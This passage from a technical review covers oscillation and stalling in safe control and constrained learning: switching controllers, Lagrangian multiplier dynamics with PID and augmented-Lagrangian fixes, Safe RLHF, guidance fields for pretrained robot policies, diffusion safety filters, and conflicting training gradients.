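Higher speed, slower steering and longer sampling intervals also make oscillation more likely. Heavier robots tend to steer more slowly. Halving CARMEL's speed reduces the limiting corridor width only to about 1.3 metres, because the width varies with the cube root of the speed. Koren and Borenstein note that most researchers worked in simulation or with slow robots, where these problems remain hidden. Their vector field histogram steered CARMEL smoothly with the same motors and sampling time, so the hardware was not the only cause of the oscillation.

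### Switching and steep penalties

Suppose a task controller drives a robot toward a wall at 1 metre per second. When the distance falls below 0.5 metres, a safety controller takes over and drives the robot back at 3 metres per second. If the program checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, a robot at 0.55 metres moves to 0.45, 0.75, 0.65 and back to 0.55, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. Engineers call such rapid switching chattering. Checking ten times as often makes the swings a tenth as large but ten times as frequent. The robot cannot settle because its velocity jumps from 1 metre per second toward the wall to 3 away from it, and is not zero at any distance.

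Hysteresis, which Berkane and Bisoffi's controller uses to prevent repeated switching, would help less here. If the safety controller stayed on until the robot was 1 metre away, the program would switch less often, but the swings would be larger. Hysteresis works in their controller because the avoidance mode takes the robot past the obstacle, after which the controller does not need to switch back to avoidance.

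A gradual switch, in which the safety controller's share of the command rises linearly from 0 to 1 across a band of width $B$, can remove the chatter. The two commands cancel where that share is one quarter. From one check to the next, the robot's distance from this point changes by a factor of $1-0.4/B$, with $B$ in metres. The robot therefore settles if the band is wider than 0.2 metres, and does so without overshooting if the band is at least 0.4 metres wide.

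Training methods can also switch between objectives. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) lists reward-constraint switching among the established approaches to safe training. Such a method improves the reward while the policy is within its safety limit and reduces violations when it is not, so its updates can chatter across the limit as the robot does. The paper also describes a method that replaces the hard switch with a soft one and allows some slack around the limit.

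Large steps across a steep penalty can produce similar swings without any switch. In the first robot-and-obstacle example, the pull and the push balanced at (−1, 0), half a unit from the keep-out zone. The potential's second derivative along the line is 33 there, so a step of length $s$ multiplies a small deviation by $1-33s$. With $s=0.05$, the robot overshoots by less at each step and settles. With $s=0.1$, it moves back and forth irregularly, between about 0.36 and 1.32 units from the zone. A steeper penalty requires shorter steps, even when the equilibrium does not move.

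### How a multiplier goes in circles

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, with updates that make well-rewarded actions more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, such as one point for each contact with a hazard, and a limit $b$ on the average cost. If the policy with parameters $\theta$ earns the average reward $J(\theta)$ and incurs the average cost $C(\theta)$, the Lagrangian method combines them into

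$$J(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(C(\theta)-b\big).$$

The policy's parameters move to increase this quantity, while the multiplier $\lambda$ changes at a rate proportional to $C-b$ but never drops below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation.

The price depends on the sum of past violations, so it lags behind the policy. The simplest case has one parameter, which could describe how closely a robot cuts corners. Let the reward and the cost both equal $\theta$, and let the limit be zero. Then

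$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=1-\lambda,\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\theta.$$

The correct solution is $\theta=0$ with a penalty weight of $\lambda=1$, where the penalty exactly offsets the reward. Suppose training starts at $\theta=0$ with $\lambda=0.5$. The penalty is too weak, so the policy begins to violate the limit, and $\theta$ reaches 0.5 by the time $\lambda$ reaches 1. The violation then shrinks, but $\lambda$ keeps rising until the violation is gone, reaching 1.5. The penalty is now too strong, so $\theta$ falls below zero. The policy stays further within the limit than necessary until $\lambda$ has dropped below 1 and $\theta$ has climbed back to zero.

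The squared distance from the right answer, $r^2=\theta^2+(\lambda-1)^2$, has time derivative $2\theta(1-\lambda)+2(\lambda-1)\theta=0$, so the pair $(\theta,\lambda)$ circles the right answer forever at a constant distance.

Finite steps make the oscillation worse. If both quantities update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies $r$ by $\sqrt{1.01}$. While $\lambda$ stays positive, $r$ doubles in about 139 steps, or a little over two turns. Once the circle is large enough for $\lambda$ to reach its floor at zero, the floor stops further growth, but the swings continue. If the policy instead responds to the updated multiplier at each step, the circle neither grows steadily nor shrinks.

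Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) generalise this example to many variables in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. They point out that the usual guarantees cover only the average over all steps. When the steps trace a circle, their average is the centre, which is the right answer, but developers deploy the policy from the last step.

Real objectives usually curve, and this can provide damping. If the reward is $\theta-\tfrac12a\theta^2$ and the multiplier changes at the rate $\eta\theta$, the two equations combine into

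$$\ddot\theta+a\dot\theta+\eta\theta=0.$$

This is the equation of a damped spring. The swings die out when $a>0$, and they never start when $\eta\le a^2/4$. A slow multiplier therefore prevents oscillation, and proofs that the Lagrangian method converges typically assume one. But the policy may violate its limit for a long time before a slow multiplier takes full effect.

### Swings in training

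The same pattern appears in deep reinforcement learning. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained simulated robots in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which robots must reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. With the plain multiplier, the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the environments. In one task with a four-legged robot, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the circling example.

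When Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate, the cost swings became smaller and shorter and eventually disappeared. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), however, warns that a high learning rate causes excessive oscillation. The circling example suggests how both can be right. If the multiplier changes at the rate $\eta\theta$, its swings are $\sqrt\eta$ times as large as those of the cost, so a fast multiplier can keep the cost near its limit while its own value swings widely. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, the fast multiplier jumped between extremes, and the final rewards were lower.

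A single multiplier applies the same penalty everywhere, although some states are more dangerous than others, so some newer methods train a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can worsen the oscillation. When the network raises the penalty at a hazard, it may also raise it in safe states nearby. When the policy stops visiting a hazard, the network may lose the penalty it had learned there. The policy then swings between violating its constraints and being too cautious, at different times in different states.

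### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as a controller. The plain update is integral control, because it adds up past errors. They add two terms from the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers common in industry:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,(C-b)+K_I\,I+K_D\,\max(0,\,C-C_{\text{prev}})\big).$$

$I$ is the accumulated violation and $C_{\text{prev}}$ is the cost at the previous update. The proportional term responds to the current violation and drops to zero as soon as the violation ends. The derivative term increases the penalty while the cost is still rising toward the limit.

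In the circling example, the proportional term changes the policy's equation to $\dot\theta=1-I-K_P\theta$, while $\dot I=\theta$. This term supplies the missing damping, as curvature would. With steps of 0.1, any $K_P$ slightly above 0.1 makes the path spiral inward, and $K_P=2$ removes the oscillation. When $K_P$ exceeds about 20, the steps overshoot, as they did with the steep penalty.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. On a difficult task with the four-legged robot, the proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise over a wide range of multiplier learning rates, and rewards stayed relatively high. On another task, the derivative term removed the initial overshoot. Multiplying all rewards by ten changed the training dynamics, because the multiplier then had to become ten times as large to have the same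 effect. Rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient made the runs with the original and multiplied rewards nearly identical.

Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after considerable tuning. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared both on eight tasks, with ten runs per setting, and found neither consistently better. When a simple robot had to reach goals with a cost limit of 10, the plain multiplier kept the cost at 9.1, but the reward was only 6.6. With PID, the reward was 22.3, but the cost reached 27.5. On a box-pushing task with a cost limit of 25, PID had both the higher reward and the lower cost.

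Their PID controller had no derivative term, and its proportional gain was 0.0001, while Stooke and colleagues used gains of 0.25 and 1. Part of the disagreement may come from these settings, though gains are hard to compare between implementations that scale costs differently. Either way, a designer cannot expect the extra terms to work without tuning.

When the limit is tight and the first policy is very unsafe, the integral term grows rapidly at the start of training and takes a long time to come down. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum of past violations with a weighted average in which old violations gradually lose influence. But once the policy meets its limit exactly, the average decays to zero and so does the penalty coefficient, which can then stay positive only if the violation persists. Stooke and colleagues keep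 the full integral for this reason.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difficult start with a controller based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The controller begins with the policy's current cost as its target and lowers the target smoothly to the real limit. It also estimates how much of the change in cost comes from influences other than the multiplier, such as noise and the policy's continued training to increase reward, and corrects for them. The table gives the percentage of training in which the cost exceeded its limit, for two simulated driving tasks and four learning algorithms.

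| Task | Algorithm | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush | PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| CarPush | TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| CarPush | DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| CarPush | TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| RacecarGoal | PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| RacecarGoal | TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| RacecarGoal | DDPG | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| RacecarGoal | TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC has the lowest rate in every row, but the differences are small in the last two. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 20 percentage points for PPO on RacecarGoal. Even the best combination exceeded its limit in 29 percent of training. In a separate test of the final policies on a swimming task, PPO's violation rate was 28 percent with PID and 14 percent with ADRC, at nearly the same reward.

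### Augmented Lagrangians and optimistic updates

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on violations to the ordinary multiplier term. For a constraint $g(\theta)=0$, the policy then minimises

$$-J(\theta)+\lambda\,g(\theta)+\tfrac c2\,g(\theta)^2.$$

The penalty acts immediately, before the multiplier has fully adjusted. In the circling example, the penalty changes the policy's equation to $\dot\theta=1-\lambda-c\theta$, the same equation that the proportional term produced.

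An optimistic update instead extrapolates from the last two violations. It changes the multiplier by

$$\eta\,g_t+\omega\,(g_t-g_{t-1}),$$

so the price rises less when the violation is already shrinking. Summed over many steps, the second part is just $\omega$ times the current violation, so this is proportional control once more. In the circling example, with steps of 0.1, $\eta=\omega=0.1$ and the multiplier updated first, the path spirals inward and its radius halves in about 138 steps.

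*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that this agreement is general. For equality constraints, the two methods produce the same sequence of policies if $\omega=c$ and the starting values match. For limits of the form $g\le0$, which are the usual kind in safe reinforcement learning, the paths can differ, but under standard conditions the methods converge locally to the same solutions. A large enough $\omega$ eliminates the oscillations near a solution. If $\omega$ is too large, the problem becomes badly conditioned, with much steeper slopes in some directions than in others, and progress slows.

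The equivalence holds only if the policy takes a single gradient step between multiplier updates, and PPO usually takes many. After the first step, an optimistic method keeps the multiplier fixed while the policy continues to change, whereas the quadratic penalty responds to every step. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in such cases.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues use one to stabilise their network of multipliers. They also compute the value that each multiplier should have after the update and train the network to predict it, rather than moving the network's parameters in the direction of the current violation. On eight simulated tasks with five runs each, the plain versions oscillated strongly. PID and an earlier augmented method reduced the oscillation but often lowered the final reward. The new method combined low costs with high rewards, and restoring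 the old learning rule made it oscillate more. The convergence proof assumes that the reward is concave and the risk convex in the policy, and that the network can represent the multipliers exactly.

The penalty also helps policies that generate actions by diffusion. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses the Lagrangian as the energy that guides each refinement of an action. The ordinary Lagrangian gives a rugged energy landscape and unstable guidance. The augmented Lagrangian, which includes the penalty, makes the landscape locally convex without changing the best policy.

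### Language models

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of replies. A version called Safe RLHF trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on separate judgments of harm, then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out, Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the limit.

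Safe RLHF uses a multiplier, so it can oscillate as robot training does. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with one prompt and two possible replies, where the more helpful reply is allowed at most 30 percent of the time. With large steps, the plain method keeps oscillating around the solution, while an optimistic method converges to it. They prove that their method's last policy converges to the optimum if training can adjust the probability of every reply directly. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in each update.

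Li and colleagues then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on about 27,000 prompts, using the published reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. In the optimistic version, they replaced the multiplier's current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$. This version met the safety limit with competitive rewards, while the plain version ended with worse safety. However, they chose learning rates high enough to make the plain method unstable. The experiment therefore shows that optimism makes training at high learning rates more robust, but not how often oscillation occurs at ordinary settings. Reward and cost models, rather than people, scored the final replies.

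## Adding guidance fields to pretrained robot policies

In the potential fields of the earlier sections, a designer wrote every signal by hand. When a field steers a pretrained policy, one of the signals is learned from data. For example, the policy may have learned from demonstrations how to move a robot arm around a kitchen, while the added field supplies what the demonstrations could not contain, such as the current positions of obstacles. Nobody can write the learned signal as a formula and solve for its equilibria, so most of the evidence about stalls comes from experiments.

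### How the field reaches the action

At each refinement of an action chunk $A$, Song and colleagues subtract an energy gradient, clipped and multiplied by the guidance weight $\lambda$, from the learned velocity $v_\theta(A,o)$, where $o$ is the observation. An unfinished chunk is mostly noise, so there is no point in checking whether it would hit the table. The program therefore first estimates the finished chunk. If $\tau$ is the progress of the refinement from 0 to 1, the estimate is

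$$\tilde A=A+(1-\tau)\,v_\theta(A,o),$$

which is where the chunk would end up if it kept its present velocity. The energies then score points along the path that this estimate would produce.

The logarithmic energy around obstacles pushes with a strength of 1 divided by the distance to the surface, so the push is ten times stronger at one centimetre than at ten. It acts only within a set range, 15 centimetres in the pick-and-place tasks. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, finds the target for the attractive bowl in the camera image. A third energy places such bowls along a whole path, taken from a person's hand movement or a motion planner.

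The program deletes the robot's target object from the obstacle map before computing any distances. Otherwise that object would repel the gripper, and the robot would stop beside its goal.

The effect of such a field is easy to calculate when every demonstration of a situation contains the same action $a^*$ and the network has learned it perfectly. The learned velocity is then $(a^*-A)/(1-\tau)$, which pulls harder towards $a^*$ as the refinement nears its end. In the last of $N$ equal steps, this pull covers the whole remaining distance to $a^*$, which erases the effect of all earlier guidance. The guidance in that last step shifts the result by only $\lambda/N$ times the clipped gradient.

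If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a small push from the guidance early on can decide which side the policy takes. So this kind of guidance is good at choosing among motions the policy already knows, but it can do little if all of those motions hit the obstacle.

### Gains and trade-offs

Song and colleagues tested the method on two pretrained policies, GR00T N1.6 in simulation and $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real arm. They ran 50 trials per setting in simulation and ten trials on each of nine real tasks. They report that success rose from 28.7 to 82.4 percent and safety from 7.0 to 81.0 percent. In simulation, an episode is unsafe if the robot's body touches fixed furniture even once, but it can still count as a success.

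Part of the gain comes from choosing a good starting point. The program draws several noise samples, roughly refines each and keeps the one with the lowest energy. In a test of the components, this selection alone raised success by 8 percent and reduced collisions by 18 percent. Using only guidance during refinement raised success by 20 percent and reduced collisions by 34 percent, and combining the two gave 26 and 46 percent.

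The guidance also beat an optimiser that repaired each chunk after the policy had finished it. Badly unsafe chunks were hard to repair this way. The guidance's extra computation cuts the control rate from 30 to about 15 cycles per second. That was still fast enough for the arm to react to a person blocking its way, although longer sampling intervals were one of the causes of CARMEL's oscillation.

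Song and colleagues tested the effect of guidance strength by varying the collision weight in a pick-and-place task, with the selection of starting noise switched off. Safety improved as the weight rose, but at very high weights the guidance competed with the policy's own task and success fell. They saw the same trade-off in a task that involved turning a sink spout, when they changed the number of probe points, the points on the robot where the program evaluates the collision energy.

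| Probe points | Success (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 8 |
| Gripper | 84 | 14 |
| Top of the arm | 76 | 40 |
| Gripper and top | 72 | 48 |
| Gripper, top and middle | 66 | 58 |
| These three plus left and right | 66 | 62 |

With 50 trials per row, the number of safe trials rises from 4 to 31, which is far too much to be chance. The fall in success from 76 to 66 percent is only five trials and could be chance. However, safety also rose while success fell in another experiment on the same task. When Song and colleagues added noise to the depth measurements, obstacles appeared larger, and as the noise grew, safety rose from 48 to 74 percent while success fell from 72 to 48 percent.

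A stalled arm doesn't collide with anything, so a field that stalls the robot more often would produce this pattern. A field that pushes the gripper off the spout would also produce it, and the two rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Song and colleagues also combined a pull toward the right object with a push away from obstacles in a cluttered scene. Each signal helped on its own, and the two together helped more. They conclude that their method can coordinate different objectives "without destructive interference". However, their appendix shows that the signals worked well together only in certain ranges of the two weights, and that too much of one signal could harm the other's aim or even its own. The claim therefore holds for well-chosen weights, which a person still has to set by hand. Too strong a push from one obstacle could drive the arm into another, much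 as a stronger push made CARMEL less stable in a corridor.

### Shaking the robot loose

Song and colleagues set up a cluttered scene with a local minimum and visualised the energy field to show that the pretrained policy compensates for local minima in their guidance fields. The field is nearly flat around the minimum, so the guidance there is weak. The policy learned from demonstrations in which the arm keeps moving, so it tends to output motion even at the minimum, and this motion carries the robot out.

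This is plausible, and it could work better than the random walks of classical planners, because a policy that keeps moving in one direction does not undo its own steps. The idealised example also supports this. Near the end of refinement, the learned pull is much stronger than the clipped guidance, so the finished chunk stays close to demonstrated behaviour, which rarely includes standing still.

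But the policy's motion may not move the robot out of the trap. If the policy's actions head straight through the obstacle, they push the robot further in, and the same camera image will tend to produce similar action chunks again. Because demonstrations vary in how far and how fast the arm moves, the guidance can also shorten a motion to almost nothing.

One demonstration scene is not enough to establish how often each of these happens. The reported gains don't establish it either, because they compare the guided policy with an unguided one, which has no added field and so none of its local minima to escape. The gains show that the benefit of guidance outweighs the harm from any stalls it causes. Measuring the escapes would require counting how often the robot enters a local minimum of the field and how often it gets out, with and without the policy's contribution.

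### Filtering every refinement

Soft guidance does not guarantee safety. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead applies a safety filter during generation. Its planner uses diffusion to generate a whole path at once, such as 384 waypoints through a maze. The filter is the one from the section on stalling, here with the barrier function $b$, except that time now runs from noise to finished path and the moving point is a waypoint instead of the robot.

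The path starts as noise, so some waypoints begin inside an obstacle, and the filter forces them out. Once outside, a waypoint cannot go back in, even if the direct way to its place in the path leads through the obstacle. It may get stuck at the edge until refinement ends. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap.

The basic version is called robust, and two variants postpone its strict condition, $b\ge0$. The relaxed variant lets waypoints violate the condition with a penalty. The permitted violation shrinks to zero during the refinement, and the planner then runs 50 extra steps under the full condition. The time-varying variant replaces $b\ge0$ with $b\ge\gamma$. The threshold $\gamma$ starts low enough for every noisy waypoint to meet it and rises to zero by the end, as if the obstacles grew to full size while the path formed.

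The scores in the maze experiment do not show that either variant helps. The unfiltered planner scored 1.016, the robust filter 0.770, the relaxed one 0.762 and the time-varying one 0.806, all with standard deviations above 0.7. The only evidence given that the variants address local traps is pictures of individual paths.

### Broken paths and stalled robots

Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, measured how often such traps occur. They count a path as trapped if any two successive waypoints are farther apart than a threshold that the user sets for each environment. Xiao and colleagues' definition, as Yang and colleagues give it, also requires the waypoint after the jump to lie exactly on the obstacle's boundary, where $b=0$. Yang and colleagues dropped this requirement because some paths broke apart away from any boundary and never reached the goal. The change also affects their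 own comparison, because most of their filters kept every waypoint at $b\ge0.01$, and a literal test for $b=0$ would find no traps in those paths.

For example, suppose a disc of radius 1 is centred at (0, 0), and two consecutive waypoints have targets inside it, at (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.1). The noise starts the first waypoint to the left of the disc and the second to the right. The second moves toward its target and stops at the edge of the disc, near (0.98, 0.20). The first reaches the opposite edge, near (−1, 0), where the straight line to its target runs through the disc. That point is a saddle, so the waypoint would eventually slide away, but the refinement may end first. The two waypoints would then be almost 2 units apart instead of 0.1.

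While the planner is running, the stuck waypoint behaves like the robot that stalled behind an obstacle. In the finished path, however, it leaves a gap, which a controller that follows the waypoints may drive across. Conversely, a path whose waypoints bunch up in front of a wall without any large jump would pass both definitions, although a robot that followed it would never arrive. The definitions concern the spacing of the waypoints rather than the stationary point where a robot stops.

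The gap also creates a safety problem that does not show up in the barrier values, because Yang and colleagues compute the lowest value of $b$ only over the waypoints. In the example, both waypoints are safe, but the straight line between them goes through the disc. Unfiltered planners score well with paths that run deep into the maze's extra obstacles, so these obstacles do not seem to stop the robot physically. A broken path can therefore earn a good score by crossing the forbidden zone.

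### Predicting first and correcting afterwards

The SafeFlowMatcher method avoids most broken paths by changing the order of the steps. It first generates a path with flow matching and no filter, usually in a single large step. It then corrects this path in many small steps, with the filter on. In the disc example, both waypoints now start near their targets inside the disc, and the filter pushes both out on the right, where they end about 0.2 units apart. (A predicted path through the exact centre could still split, with neighbouring waypoints pushed out on opposite sides, unless the learned velocity drew them together again.)

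During the correction, the planner multiplies the learned velocity by $\alpha(1-t)$, where $\alpha$ is a constant and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The learned velocity is the distance to the estimated finished path divided by $1-t$, so the factor keeps it from growing near the end and leaves a pull equal to $\alpha$ times the distance. If the estimate does not change, the pull with $\alpha=2$ removes about 86 percent of the remaining error. Without the factor, parts of the path became distorted near the end, and scores fell as the number of correction steps grew.

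Yang and colleagues ran each method 100 times in a maze with two extra obstacles. The score is higher when the robot reaches the goal earlier. Classifier guidance adds the gradient of a safety score without a hard condition.

| Generation | Safety method | Trap rate (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | None | 0 | 1.572 |
| Diffusion | Classifier guidance | 100 | 0.505 |
| Diffusion | Robust filter | 100 | 1.435 |
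| Diffusion | Relaxed filter | 72 | 1.442 |
| Diffusion | Time-varying filter | 69 | 1.506 |
| Flow matching | None | 0 | 1.422 |
| Flow matching | Robust filter | 100 | 1.138 |
| Flow matching | Relaxed filter | 12 | 1.401 |
| Flow matching | Time-varying filter | 41 | 1.350 |
| Predict, then correct | None | 0 | 1.632 |
| Predict, then correct | Robust filter | 2 | 1.622 |
| Predict, then correct | Relaxed filter | 0 | 1.632 |

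The three diffusion filters are the variants of SafeDiffuser, and the last row is SafeFlowMatcher. With six obstacles, SafeDiffuser produced a broken path in all 100 runs, and SafeFlowMatcher produced none.

The new order prevents broken paths. Under the robust filter, it reduces the trap rate for flow matching from 100 to 2 percent. Relaxing the filter without changing the order reduces the rate from 100 to 12 percent.

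The improvement in score has less to do with traps. With the relaxed filter, the new order raises the score by 0.231, from 1.401 to 1.632. But it also raises the score by 0.210 when there is no filter and neither planner has any traps, so almost all of the gain with the relaxed filter comes from generating better paths in general. With the robust filter, the gain is 0.484, so more than half of it may come from avoiding traps.

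A robot can still succeed when its trap rate is high. When Yang and colleagues ran the robust filter with DDIM, another way of sampling from the same diffusion model, every path counted as trapped, yet the score was 1.575, compared with 1.565 without a filter. With unusually aggressive filter settings, SafeFlowMatcher's trap rate rose to 50 percent while its score stayed at 1.633. With only four correction steps, 17 percent of its paths counted as trapped because they oscillated slightly near the obstacles, but they still reached the goal. Replacing the filter's exact formula with a numerical solver raised the trap rate from 0 to 13 percent but barely changed the score.

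Classifier guidance did worst by far. It broke every path, had the lowest score in the table and still let waypoints go almost to the centre of an obstacle. A similar method by Song and colleagues did well on robot arms. It clips large gradients and evaluates the energy on the estimated finished motion, which may explain part of the difference, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same task.

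### Checking the motion the robot carries out

In *PC-Diffuser*, Ku and Lyu (2026) object that filters like SafeDiffuser's keep successive refinements of a path in the safe set, even though the robot never carries out those refinements and a real vehicle may be unable to follow the final waypoints. Their method instead simulates, at every refinement, how a car would follow the path, filters the simulated drive and feeds the result back into the planner. The filter changes only the car's speed, not its steering, so the car stays on the planned route.

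In traffic scenes where the original planner had always crashed, the method reduced the collision rate from 100 to 10.29 percent. Because the scenes were chosen for those crashes, the drop is weak evidence of how the method performs in ordinary traffic, but the method also improved overall driving scores on two standard test sets.

This filter cannot break a path, but it can stall the car. If something blocks the route, the car has to wait until the planner proposes another one. Ku and Lyu's proof that the filter always has a solution relies on the car being able to stand still. The proof ignores the movement of other vehicles, which could hit the stopped car.

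Waiting is a bigger problem when several robots plan at once, because two robots can each wait for the other. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeDiffuser to several robots and proposes three remedies for such deadlocks. The first is the time-varying condition described above. The second makes one robot more responsible than the other for keeping them apart. The third adds a barrier function that requires a robot to keep moving toward an intermediate point, such as the next waypoint in a corridor.

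In the version where each robot predicts what its neighbours will do, unequal shares help only if the margin $m$ for prediction errors is above zero. Let $b$ be the spare distance between two robots that meet head-on, and let their shares $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ add up to 1. Robot $i$ may approach the other at a speed of at most $\rho_i\,\alpha(b)-m$, where $\alpha$ is the increasing function from the filter's safety condition. If $m=0$, both robots stop at $b=0$ whatever their shares are, and the deadlock remains. If $m>0$ and both move forward as fast as allowed, the distance settles where $\alpha(b)=2m$. Robot 1 then moves forward at speed $m(2\rho_1-1)$ and robot 2 backs away at the same speed, so with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, robot 1 slowly pushes robot 2 back.

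The progress condition addresses deadlock more directly because it requires liveness, which a pure safety filter lacks. But a robot in a narrow corridor may be unable to both move forward and keep its distance. Ravish and colleagues' safety proof assumes that the robots can meet all the conditions at once or that the program may temporarily relax them.

### Accepting, correcting or leaving alone

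*COMPASS* (Han, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a field mainly to check a policy's proposals. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model uses the instruction and one image of the scene to write a potential for each stage of the task. The potential pulls the gripper toward the right object and has bumps over objects the gripper must avoid, such as lookalikes. Further terms keep the arm clear of the table and set the gripper's angle and opening. The program also records what the robot has already packed.

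The pretrained policy then proposes chunks of 30 actions, which last one second, and the program deals with each chunk in one of three ways:

- If the arm is already close to its target, typically within 6 to 8 centimetres, the policy keeps full control as long as it stays in that area.
- If the arm is farther away, the program accepts the chunk provided that it does not enter a bump and the potential at its end is at most slightly higher than at its start.
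- Otherwise, the program replaces the chunk with small downhill steps on the potential.

The second rule lets the policy choose its path within the chunk but barely lets it end farther from the target. Suppose the target term is $\tfrac12(d/5)^2$, where $d$ is the distance to the target in centimetres, and the arm is 20 centimetres away. With the largest tolerance that Han and colleagues typically use, 0.02, a chunk may end only about a quarter of a millimetre farther from the target than it began. Song and colleagues rely on the policy's own motion to get the robot out of a local minimum, but this rule would reject most such escapes.

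Han and colleagues therefore include explicit detours. If a bump lies on the straight line to the target, or if the downhill steps stall, the program sets a temporary goal just outside the bump, above it or to one side. It returns to the real target once the direct line is clear. CARMEL's planner used intermediate goals in a similar way. A single temporary goal might not get a robot out of a deep dead end, but on a tabletop the arm can usually pass over the bump.

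Two further precautions make unwanted equilibria less likely. Each bump ends at most halfway between the edge of its object and the target, so it cannot shift the lowest point of the potential away from the target. Choi limited the reach of obstacles near the goal for the same reason. The vision-language model also adds a term only where the policy might fail without it, and switches the term off when it is no longer needed. For example, the bump over a lookalike disappears once the robot has grasped the right object.

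Han and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a two-armed robot: packing a box in a given order, putting earphones into the right cases, counting fruit into a bag, and assembling a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces were mixed with those of other puzzles. The success rate rose from 6.7 percent (4 of 60 trials) to 76.7 percent (46 of 60).

Part of this gain comes from having a plan. In one comparison, a motion planner moved the arm close to each target, following the same plan, and then handed over to the policy without further checks. On the first three tasks, the policy alone succeeded in 4 of 45 trials, this handover in 15 and the full method in 35. So the plan and the handover account for 11 of the 31 additional successes, and the field for the other 20. Giving the policy the plan in words did not help on the two tasks where Han and colleagues tried it, and the policy failed in all 30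 trials.

The field's 20 successes came mostly from keeping the policy on the right object. After a handover, the policy could still drift toward a lookalike or pick up an item it had already counted. In the earphone task, the field rejected 62 chunks that headed for an earbud of the same colour from another set. The program replaced only 13.0 percent of chunks in that task and 22.3 percent in the fruit task, and it changed none of the 5,030 chunks in which the robot inserted earbuds or handled the cases.

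None of the comparisons removes only the detours, so it is unclear how many successes depended on avoiding local minima. Probably few did, because the policy without a field mostly failed by choosing the wrong object, order or number, and rarely by standing still. Another baseline used A* search to plan all its movements on a grid. A* does not get trapped in local minima, but this baseline failed in all 60 trials, partly because its movements were too imprecise to insert an earbud or fit a puzzle piece.

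## Conflicting gradients in training

In training, $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the negative gradients of two losses and change the policy's parameters, whereas guidance fields and safety filters only steer the policy while it runs. The two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, which means that a small step along either one increases the other's loss.

Researchers have devised many rules for removing conflicts between gradients. Others doubt that these rules are needed, because conflicts are not always harmful and a well-chosen weighted sum of the gradients may lead to the same solution.

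### When a conflict does harm

A small step of size $\eta$ in the direction $d$ lowers the safety loss by about $\eta\,g_{\text{safe}}\cdot d$. If $d$ is the plain sum of the two signals and $\psi$ is the angle between them, then during a conflict

$$g_{\text{safe}}\cdot(g_{\text{task}}+g_{\text{safe}})=\|g_{\text{safe}}\|\,\big(\|g_{\text{safe}}\|-\|g_{\text{task}}\|\,|\cos\psi|\big).$$

If the task gradient $g_{\text{task}}$ and the safety gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ are equally long, a small step along their sum improves both objectives unless they point in exactly opposite directions. The step hurts safety only if $g_{\text{safe}}$ is shorter than the part of $g_{\text{task}}$ that opposes it.

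For example, let $g_{\text{task}}=(3,0)$ and $g_{\text{safe}}=(-0.8,0.6)$. The safety signal has length 1, the cosine between the two signals is −0.8, and the part of the task signal that opposes the safety signal has length 2.4. The sum of the signals is (2.2, 0.6). Its inner product with $g_{\text{safe}}$ is −1.4, so a step along the sum makes safety worse.

Different weights would avoid this. Hao and colleagues derive the exact range of weights for which a weighted sum improves both objectives. In the example, the task must receive between 21 and 29 percent of the total weight. The range depends on the angle between the two gradients and on their lengths, so it shifts during training, and a fixed weight can fall outside it. The range disappears when the gradients are exactly opposed.

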